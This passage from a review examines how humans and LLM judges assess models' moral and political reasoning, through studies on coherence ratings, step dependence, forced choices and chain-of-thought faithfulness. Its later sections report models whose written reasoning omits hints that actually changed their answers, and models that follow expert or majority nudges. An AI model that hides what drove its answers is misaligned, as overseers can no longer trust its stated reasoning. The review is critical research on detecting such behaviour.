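A rating of overall quality is not necessarily a more sensitive measure. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, estimated how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as Kant's theory of duty or Bentham's utilitarianism. The researchers then sorted the reasoning by whether it kept to one dominant theory throughout, switched and came back, or switched often.

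Three graduate assistants with a background in ethics gave 90 coherence ratings from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B also rated coherence, but only 36 of the 90 human ratings could be compared with its ratings. For the other 54, the text GPT-OSS-120B had rated was not the text the annotator had read, and in some cases it was two models' answers spliced together.

| Kind of reasoning | Average from people | Average from the LLM scorer |
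|---|---|---|
| One theory throughout | 81.2 | 92.0 |
| Switches and returns | 81.3 | 64.7 |
| Switches often | 81.2 | 60.4 |

The raters may have been insensitive to differences in the reasoning, and a good deal of evidence supports this interpretation. They used only nine different numbers, and 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80. Their instructions included a table that prescribed 85 to 100 for reasoning with no switches and 20 to 50 for reasoning with three or more, and each item had its category printed at the top. Yet only 23 ratings fell within the prescribed range. Agreement between raters was also low (an ICC of .395 for a single rater). The three averages differed by only 0.10 points, whereas Huang and colleagues calculate that sampling noise alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.6.

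The other reading is that the scorer's ratings mainly show that it could follow a rule about labels, rather than judge coherence. Huang and colleagues gave it the theory label for every step and told it to score reasoning that holds to one theory from 80 to 100 and reasoning that switches from 20 to 50. The annotators saw no labels for individual steps and had to infer the switches from the prose.

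Huang and colleagues decline to choose between these two readings, which are compatible. The one about the scorer is hard to doubt, given its instructions. It is less clear why the people's ratings were so flat. They may have been careless, or they may have been flat because switching theories isn't incoherent. The car-ban paragraph starts with pollution and injuries and ends with what disabled residents would need. It moves from consequences towards fairness, and it would be odd to mark it down for that.

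Other results from the same study support this. In a separate experiment, six models got 60.8 percent of moral questions right when they reasoned in steps and could mix theories, and 53.4 percent when they had to keep to one. The annotators also judged 94.4 percent of the switches between theories they examined to be logically justified. The paper presents this as confirmation of its automatic analysis, but the automatic scores seem to contradict the annotators' judgements almost completely. The scorer rated how well the reasoning justified its switches on a scale from 0 to 1, and reasoning that never switched automatically got a 1. Such reasoning made up 16 to 18 percent of the total, and the overall average was about 0.19, so reasoning that did switch must have scored close to 0.

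So the annotators may have been right and the scorer wrong. But they may just as easily have approved nearly every switch for the same reason they gave so many 80s. An average coherence score of 81 is weak evidence of coherence when the annotators never gave anything a low score.

### Which sentence depended on which

Judging causes is harder, and people do worse at it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied whether people can tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one in the long text that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

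They found the true dependencies by *step removal*. Take a target sentence, delete one earlier sentence, leave everything else in place, and have the model write the target again. If the meaning of the new sentence differs from the original, the target depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, with q as the question, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ as the sentences before the target sₜ, and M as the model's next sentence:

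s_c influences sₜ if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) differ in meaning.

The model always generated its most probable next token, so random variation couldn't explain a change. The researchers used a second language model to judge whether the meaning had changed, and kept only clear cases. They also reviewed 200 of the sentences by hand and found no errors.

One question in the test concerns James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The model's target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to say which of these earlier sentences it depended on:

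| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | A remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the problem, with the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The right answer is C. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of writing the target. B looks like the obvious choice, and is the best reason for the target sentence, because it contains the fact that the target repeats. But the model still wrote the target without B, presumably because the question also gives the 60 metres.

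Levy and colleagues gave 50 such questions to 80 people with university degrees. They explained the task in terms of deletion, showed how the target would begin if the crucial sentence were missing, and paid bonuses for good scores. Participants answered 29.0 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. People who had a scientific background or used AI often did no better than others, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

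The average covers two models. People got 37.8 percent right when DeepSeek-R1 had written the text, but 20.9 percent when Qwen3-32B had. The second figure is below chance, which suggests that readers weren't just guessing about Qwen3. They seem to have had an idea of what matters in such a text, and it led them to the wrong sentences. Each model supplied only about half of the questions, so the difference may be partly due to which questions were chosen.

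Agreement among readers did not help much either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants picked the same option, and these majority choices were right on 10 questions, or 40 percent. The paper's abstract gives 42 percent, but its introduction, results and discussion all give 40, which must be correct because 42 percent of 25 is not a whole number. Picking options at random would yield ten or more correct answers about 7 percent of the time, so this result could be luck.

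On the other 15 questions, the most popular answer was wrong. In one of them, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most people chose the sentence that first stated the "four times" fact, but the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so the first mention wasn't needed. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", even though the question and another sentence also gave that number. It's hard to see how a reader could have predicted this from the text.

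If most raters choose the same sentence, they may all have picked whatever seemed a plausible reason, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. So their agreement isn't evidence that they can follow the model's reasoning.

The test is demanding. The questions were primary-school arithmetic problems that both models always solved. Readers had to predict the next sentence, which can change because the model takes up the same points in a different order. A reader could fail to predict that sentence and still know which consideration settled the final answer. Someone who asks whether the point about buses kept the AI from rating the car ban a 5 is asking about the final answer.

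### Which step changed the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the chance that the model ends with the answer it actually gave:

importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance of that answer before the step

To estimate these chances, they stopped the model at each step and let it finish 50 times from there. In reinforcement learning this quantity is called the step's *advantage*.

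In the invented car-ban example, the model might have a 45 percent chance of ending on a 4 before it writes the sentence about buses and 65 percent afterwards. That sentence would then have an importance of 0.20. If the chance were already 99 percent before the model wrote anything, no sentence could have much positive importance, however sensible.

This differs from step removal because, as Du and colleagues explain, a step can be necessary without being important. Suppose a model is evaluating a logical expression, and one step works out part of it. The answer depends on getting that part right. But a capable model would have got it right on every run, so the step doesn't change the probability of the final answer and its importance is zero.

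Reasoning steps that look alike can differ greatly in how they affect a model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and that chance didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent because the model had found a wrong sign.

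Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. They counted a step as important if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points, which fewer than 3 percent of steps did. Because the true values are estimates, they calculated the best score any judge could achieve with such noisy data. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of that score on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

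Training helped, but unevenly. Judges trained on the task reached roughly half of the ceiling when the model's final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20 percent of it when the answer was right. Even the success with wrong answers may be partly due to a simple cue, because the important step in those cases is often the one that states the answer.

These tests used mathematics problems and involved no human readers, who might notice things that language models miss. The judges were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Still, people would have the same text to work from, and even trained judges found little evidence in it of which steps mattered in a correct solution. It is also uncertain how the results carry over to political questions, which have no agreed right answer to separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

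Du and colleagues measured how important each reasoning step was on some moral questions, but not whether judges could tell which steps were important. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. In 42 percent of the responses, no step counted as important. Either the verdict was nearly settled before the model wrote its first sentence, or the model moved toward it in steps too small to detect. Those responses contained no decisive reason for a rater to identify.

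### Better tasks for readers

People do much better when the evidence they need is in the text they are reading. In Park and colleagues' study, readers found about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented facts, and in Jiang and colleagues' study, readers identified GPT-4o's assigned stance every time. So a support check should catch many cases in which a paragraph argues against car bans but appears beside a score of 4.

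Several raters would catch more of them. The table shows what would happen if three people with the detection rates from Park and colleagues' study judged each piece of reasoning independently, and the majority decided:

| Reasoning | One reader reports an error | Majority of three reports an error |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 6% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 34% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 77% |
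| Invented fact | 66.3% | 74% |

A majority vote improves every row except omissions, which it makes worse because the many readers who miss an omission outvote the few who notice it. This assumes that all omissions are equally hard to spot, which is surely false, but it shows why hiring more raters doesn't always help.

Length makes a model's reasoning even harder to judge. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in models' reasoning described long texts as repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed course. Some checked the initial plan, others checked the key assumptions, and one went straight to the passages where the model repeated itself. Readers who approve the same text may therefore have checked different parts of it.

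A list of what good reasoning should contain would give all readers the same things to look for. *MOREBENCH* (2025) provides such lists for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). For the car ban, a list might include "considers residents who cannot walk far" with a weight of +2, and "claims without evidence that bans always help shops" with a weight of −2.

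With such a list, a reader can check for omissions without having to think of the missing considerations herself, because an expert has already written them down. People also seem able to do this consistently. Two experts who independently graded three models' responses against the criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.75. Agreement on the coherence ratings was lower, as one would expect, with an ICC of .395, though the two statistics can't be compared exactly. Language models can do some of this grading too. The best LLM judge scored 77.46 out of 100 against the experts' grades, on a measure that counts both missed criteria and false matches.

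Rubrics may also reduce the influence of the rater's own opinion, if the criteria don't favour one side. In a test for such bias, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, and an LLM judge scored them against the criteria. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. With only 30 cases, the test could have missed a small bias, and it doesn't show how human graders with strong opinions would apply the same criteria.

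The result depends on who wrote the list of criteria and how. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed *MOREBENCH* and found that part of its sceptical verdict on language models came from the wording and coverage of the criteria rather than the quality of the models' moral analysis. It recommends that future tests give humans and models the same tasks and accept more than one reasonable approach to a case. The reanalysis does not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

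## Observed cases where the reasoning and the scored answer diverge

In the experiments on readers, researchers planted the errors. Models' ordinary outputs also contain mismatches between reasoning and score, of at least five kinds. The table gives an invented example of each, using the car-ban question.

| Kind of mismatch | Example | Support check | Answer recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that favour another option | A paragraph against the ban, with a 4 | Catches it if raters read carefully | Catches it |
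| Balanced reasons before a forced choice | As much about lost trade as about clean air, then "agree" | Mostly misses it, because nothing in the text rules out "agree" | Catches it, because raters can't tell which side the model chose |
| A refusal turned into a number | "I don't take sides on this", stored as a 3 | May miss it, because a 3 looks neutral | Catches it only if raters may answer "no position" |
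| An answer extracted wrongly | "I considered a 2, but my rating is 4", stored as a 2 | Catches it if raters see the stored 2 | Catches it |
| The same reasons for opposite answers | "Residents know their own streets best", with a 4 in one run and a 2 in another | Misses it if each rater sees one run | Catches it if the study covers both runs, because raters will predict the same score twice |

### Reasons that favour another option

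If a model writes a paragraph against car bans but gives a score of 4, indicating agreement with a ban, the researcher shouldn't treat either output as its position yet. She should ask again, replacing the numbers with the words "agree" and "disagree". If the answer is now "disagree", the model probably misread the scale, and the paragraph reflected its position better than the score did. If the answer is still "agree" while the reasoning argues against the ban, she has no single position to report.

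In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) report mismatches of this kind in moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas in three prompt styles and collected more than 600 responses. One dilemma was whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. An LLM judge assigned each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development.

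| Stages | Typical reasons | Models' responses | Typical share among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | About 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, rules | 13% | About 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles, universal ethics | 86% | About 20% |

Kasat and colleagues left comparing these labels with human readings to future work. They tried three LLM judges, and the average stage each assigned ranged from 5.35 to 5.47, but similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual responses. The paper's numbers also conflict. In the main results, 10 percent of responses are at Stage 4, but in the appendix only two models have any responses at that stage, about 11 percent of each model's total, which would be less than 2 percent overall.

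Kasat and colleagues cross-tabulated the stage of the reasoning with the action the model chose. Overall, the two were fairly strongly associated (Cramér's V was .61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). But "a subset" of models paired reasoning at Stages 5–6 with actions more typical of Stages 3–4, a mismatch the paper calls *moral decoupling*. It gives no count of these models. It names three with the largest gaps (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B) and two with the smallest (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking).

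A stage label probably can't contradict an action, because Kohlberg's stages classify the kind of reason a person gives, and the same kind of reason can support either choice. At Stage 5, one person might argue that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than property, while another might argue that he shouldn't because everyone depends on laws that people can't set aside when it suits them.

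The appendix nevertheless codes actions as rule-breaking or rule-following, and predicts that the highest stages will go with rule-breaking. Nearly all the responses followed the rule in a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and nearly all broke it in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas. The appendix itself concludes that the choice depended on the dilemma, not the model. A model that defends the doctor's honesty by appealing to the patient's right to make her own decisions has given a principled reason for following a rule, which is coherent. The V of .61 doesn't show that reasons and actions fit together either, because it would be just as high if the highest-stage reasoning always came with rule-following.

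Finding real contradictions requires comparing the reasons in each response with the action it recommends. A response that puts life above property in every case but concludes that Heinz should not steal contradicts itself. A support check would be a good way to count such responses, but Kasat and colleagues didn't run one. Their results suggest that models use principled language in nearly every dilemma, but we still don't know how often the models' choices contradict it.

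### Balanced reasons before a forced choice

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of the 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models had pressed the models to pick an option.

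Ten models of the time received the statements with the four options but no instruction to choose one. Five of the models, including all four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave at most one usable answer. The most compliant model gave usable answers to only 75.8 percent of the statements. Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable responses. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. The model argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused to answer in 6.

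When pressed to answer, the GPT-3.5 models gave usable answers at least 80.6 percent of the time. The GPT-4 models hardly ever did, even when the prompt included the warning that otherwise "I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". Scores for answers obtained this way reflect choices that the model would usually not have made without pressure.

A rater who reads arguments for both sides followed by "agree" has little reason to object, because the text supports "agree" and "disagree" equally well. Raters who couldn't see the choice would have to guess it, and the researcher could infer from their failure to identify it that the reasoning favors neither answer.

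Röttger and colleagues also had two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

GPT-4 classified the texts, and its labels matched human readings on 99 of the 100 sampled from Mistral and all 100 from GPT-3.5, so classification errors can't explain these switches.

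Small changes in the wording of the question also changed the models' answers. Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the multiple-choice question, some of which asked for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

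*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used the same ten wordings with four small open models and obtained 2,693 complete test results. Wording affected the scores, but technical settings such as temperature (how random the output is) hardly did.

They also trained each model further on eight collections of text, four political and four neutral. Each test produced two scores, making 32 comparisons with the original models for each type of text. The neutral text shifted the score significantly in 26 comparisons and the political text in 24. If the scores measured political opinions, neutral text should have had much less effect. However, these counts leave out the size and direction of the shifts, so political text may still have moved the scores further or in a more consistent direction.

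Defenders of the test can reply that the general direction of the results is more stable than the individual answers. Röttger and colleagues reworded the question for two models, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the fixed options because they make large-scale comparison practical, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. But if those questionnaires all use fixed options, Campbell and Fiske would expect some agreement simply because the method is shared. The 2025 paper limits its claim to positions on this test.

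*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used 300 prompt configurations, designed so that a model that ignored the content of the statements would end up near the centre. The larger models still mostly landed on the libertarian left. The paper describes this as a tendency among models that engage reliably with the statements, not as proof that every model has a stable preference.

### Weighing both sides and still choosing

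Some of these mismatches are reasonable. A voter in a referendum on car bans may see strong arguments on both sides and still choose one. A model that sets out both sides and then picks "agree" may have made a similar choice. If a model will have to make decisions in use, such as whether to approve or reject posts on a website, its forced choice may be more relevant than its reasoning.

This defence assumes that the choice reflects at least a slight real leaning. Some evidence supports that, since GPT-3.5 never contradicted itself across all ten wordings on 39 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 48. But if the change of format only reversed slight leanings, it should have reversed some in each direction. Instead, all 42 switches between multiple choice and free text went from agreement to disagreement. Either a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or a tendency to disagree in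 opinion pieces would explain that.

A forced choice should count as the model's leaning only if the model makes the same choice when the wording and format change. Otherwise, the balanced text better describes what the model favours, and the researcher should report that the model took no side.

People's answers also depend on wording. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this but say that models are clearly much less stable. Kamal and colleagues go further and claim that people don't change their answers when the instruction changes from "answer this question" to "state your opinion". Neither group tested its prompts on people, so the size of the difference is unknown.

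### Refusals and misread answers

A number assigned to a refusal shouldn't count as a position, whether a researcher or the software assigned it. Researchers can report refusals separately, as the political audit did, but they need to define what counts as one. In 95 of the 100 responses that Röttger and colleagues read, the model disclaimed having an opinion, but only 6 responses counted as refusals.

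van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, show how much depends on asking for a verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. In one test, the researchers sent the models only the post, without asking for a verdict. The models gave no verdict in 21.0 percent of their replies, by the study's automatic count. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. In all, 55.0 percent of the verdicts differed from the ones that the same models had given in the original format.

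Part of that 55.0 percent comes from extraction errors. The free-form replies had no labels, so GPT-4.1-mini labelled them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared its labels with those of two people on a sample weighted towards ambiguous replies. The two people agreed with each other on 67.8 percent of the replies, but with GPT-4.1-mini on only 47.5 and 55.9 percent. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 40 percent of the replies as having no verdict, compared with 15 to 19 percent for the people, probably because it treated hedged advice as a refusal to judge.

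Mistaken "no verdict" labels can't account for the whole difference between the formats. Even if every "no verdict" label in the main test hid an unchanged verdict, about 34 percent of the verdicts would still have differed. Some of those differences may also be misreadings. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the people much better when the task was only to say whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, with a kappa between .79 and .90.

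When software extracts the wrong answer from a reply, the researcher should use the answer that people find when they read the text. This works for "I considered a 2, but my rating is 4". It works less well for a reply that sympathises with the narrator and gently suggests an apology, because two careful readers may disagree about whom it blames. If they do, no single label is correct, and the researcher should report the disagreement.

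### The same reasons for opposite answers

In Smith's survey, one respondent feared a street because it was quiet and another felt safe for the same reason. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) searched a far larger collection of answers for repeated justifications. Six models each responded to the 62 Political Compass statements under 420 combinations of persona and instruction, producing 156,240 responses. Some personas were far left and others far right.

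About 70,000 of the responses were free text. Wright and colleagues separated texts supporting a statement from those opposing it, split them into sentences, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They discarded very small and very large groups and had a language model remove groups that gave no reason for the stance. This left 584 recurring justifications, which they call *tropes*. One was that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances and has medical benefits.

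On the statements about social values, Wright and colleagues found 32 tropes under every political persona. Their abstract concludes that models repeat similar justifications even when their stances differ. But their method couldn't have shown that models give the same reasons for opposite answers, because they separated supporting and opposing texts before grouping the sentences. They did this because they thought it unlikely that a trope would serve both sides. They would have counted a sentence that appeared on both sides as two tropes.

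The shared tropes show that personas with very different multiple-choice results can argue for the same side of a statement, with the same reason, when they write freely. The overall score doesn't reflect that similarity. The finding covers only a small part of the text, since the tropes account for 20,597 of about 570,000 sentences.

A direct test would group all the sentences and count how often the same reason appears on both sides of one statement. If a model's output includes the reason that residents know their own streets best in every run, but the score is 4 in half the runs and 2 in the rest, that reason doesn't explain the difference between the two answers. The spread of scores over many runs describes the model better than either score, so neither should count as its position by itself.

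### Verdicts that change with the telling

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found the reverse pattern, in which the facts stay the same while the verdict and its reasons change together. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he had overstepped.

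Each explanation fits its own verdict, so a support check or answer recovery could approve all of them. The different verdicts may be justified if the man's defensiveness is evidence of how he treated her. They are harder to justify when the researchers only retold the story in the third person or moved the instructions.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
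| A trivial edit to the story | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| A retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| A request for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

Moving the instructions to a separate message, with the verdict still first, flipped almost as many verdicts as the last row shows. The flips in the last row may therefore have had nothing to do with writing the reasons first.

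When the story changed, verdicts flipped most often where blame was shared or absent. Verdicts that blamed only the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time. This fits the defence that a model may weigh both sides of a hard case and narrowly favour one.

Some models also write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva analysed 9,831 traces from three such models. They looked for *verification*, where the model rechecks its conclusion or considers another interpretation. Two people marked 100 traces and agreed in 94.9 percent of cases (kappa .90) on whether verification was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the full set.

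The main text reports verification in 45.8 percent of the traces, but the appendix reports it in 85.6 percent. The agreement statistics suggest that the two figures come from separate rounds of annotation with different standards. A kappa of .90 with 94.9 percent agreement is possible only if the two raters found verification in roughly half of their traces, but about three-quarters of the traces in the sample described in the appendix contained it. Raters who share a definition can agree closely and still get a very different result from raters who use another.

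Much of the rechecking was superficial. According to the appendix, only 28.4 percent of traces included a check that might have changed the verdict. The share was 50.0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 14.0 percent for QwQ-32B, which often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on one.

By the main text's measure, verification was also more common in cases with unstable verdicts. When verification appeared in all three structured formats, the verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it never appeared. Hard cases probably cause both the verification and the instability. A rater who is impressed when a model checks its reasoning may well be looking at one of its less stable verdicts. Turning on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet made little difference, raising agreement across the three formats from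 67.8 to 69.2 percent.

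## Experiments that test whether the reasoning produced the answer

Most of the mismatches described so far can be detected from the text, at least by someone who compares several runs. But an AI can also give reasons that fit its answer perfectly but did not lead to it. Readers can't tell this from the text, and Levy and colleagues' participants could barely tell which sentence in a model's reasoning had influenced the next. Researchers therefore test for it by changing one thing and observing what happens to the answer.

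| What the researcher changes | Invented example with the car ban | Sign that the stated reasons aren't the full cause |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Adds "A professor of transport would answer 2" | The rating drops to 2, and the paragraph never mentions the professor |
| The reasoning | Starts the model off with an argument against the ban | The model ignores the argument and still answers 4 |
| The internal state | Strengthens a pattern of activity that accompanies agreement | The rating rises to 5, and the paragraph becomes more favourable to match |

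### Changing the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the first design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. They also used questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, about two people who differ in one attribute, such as age or religion. According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which reuses these questions, models rely on social biases that their explanations don't cite.

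*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, applied the design to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

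Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Have a classifier decide whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

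A model's faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it acknowledges the hint. Young found 10,276 switches using 498 questions and five kinds of written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models had acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Two of the newest models, Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, had rates of 68.3 and 73.1 percent.

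These rates depend heavily on the classifier. Young also used a second one, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other LLM judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
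| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is among the least acknowledged hints in one column and among the most acknowledged in the other. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds, the keyword search would count that as acknowledgement and Claude might not. Young compared the two classifiers with each other but not with human readings, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

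Some of the switches may also be coincidences. Young tried a sixth manipulation, which only reordered the options, and the answer moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a change of prompt causes that many switches by chance, more than a quarter of the 650 switches under the "you chose this before" hint had nothing to do with the hint, so the models had no influence to acknowledge in those cases. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint from 35.5 to about 50 percent.

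DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young's results therefore do not establish that models have become more open since 2025. All 12 models in Young's test were open-weight, so the results may not carry over to closed ones.

The most useful result for someone planning a human check is that the models' replies often left out a hint that their reasoning mentioned. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93.0 percent of the traces and none of the replies. A rater who reads only the reply would miss an influence that is explicit in the trace.

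### Hints on moral questions

Those tests used factual questions. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, added the same kinds of nudge to both factual and moral questions, telling nine mostly older models that experts or a majority favoured one of two answers. They then classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model had abandoned the benchmark's answer after a misleading nudge.

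| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning reached the original answer, but the model then gave the other one | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| The nudge had affected the reasoning itself | 62.8% | 81.6% |

A support check could catch the cases in the top row, because the reasoning contradicts the answer. It would miss most of the cases in the bottom row, which were more common on moral questions. Asking for reasoning before the answer raised the rate at which the models gave up the benchmark's moral answer from 37.1 to 50.7 percent.

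The paper's main claim is weaker. Kim and Flanigan report that models follow moral nudges equally often whether these point towards the benchmark's answer or away from it, and call this a distinct failure. But before any nudge, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect it to resist nudges in one direction more than the other. The comparison of reasoning in the table is less affected by this problem because it measures only whether the reasoning still reached the model's first answer.

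In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The hint was a professor's supposed answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each one, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They put the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

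The model gave the hinted answer more often as it was given more of the borrowed reasoning, although it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence accounted for it. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall and when to reconsider. These models often begin a correction with the word "Wait", which appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint.

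Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The written reasoning helped to produce the answer, which complicates the idea that an AI decides first and invents reasons afterwards. A reader who took the reasoning as the cause would be partly right, but she wouldn't know why it had gone that way, or that it would probably have gone differently without the professor's hint. The evidence comes from a small model and from cases selected because the hint had worked, so it doesn't show how common nudged reasoning is.

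### Changing the reasoning

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) first let a model answer a question normally. They then ask it again, but insert a flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue from there. Each inserted argument supports a different answer from the one the model's own reasoning had favoured.

An output is *stance-consistent* if its reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all favour the same option. The model may also change sides, provided it identifies what was wrong with the earlier argument. The reasoning has *causal influence* if the insertion changes the stance of either the model's later reasoning or its final answer. With o as the normal output and o′ as the output after the insertion, χ as consistency and κ as influence,

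reasoning is faithful if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1.

Han and colleagues applied this to 12 open-weight models and 7,186 problems in seven areas. The table gives the percentage of cases that met all three conditions, overall and in two of the areas.

| Model | All areas | Mathematics | Legal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 68.5 | 44.9 | 80.4 |
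| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2 | 32.6 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 29.5 | 70.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 58.7 | 33.5 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5 | 33.0 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5 | 31.3 | 80.5 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46.3 | 7.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 38.0 | 48.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 24.9 | 59.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5 | 16.1 | 39.6 |
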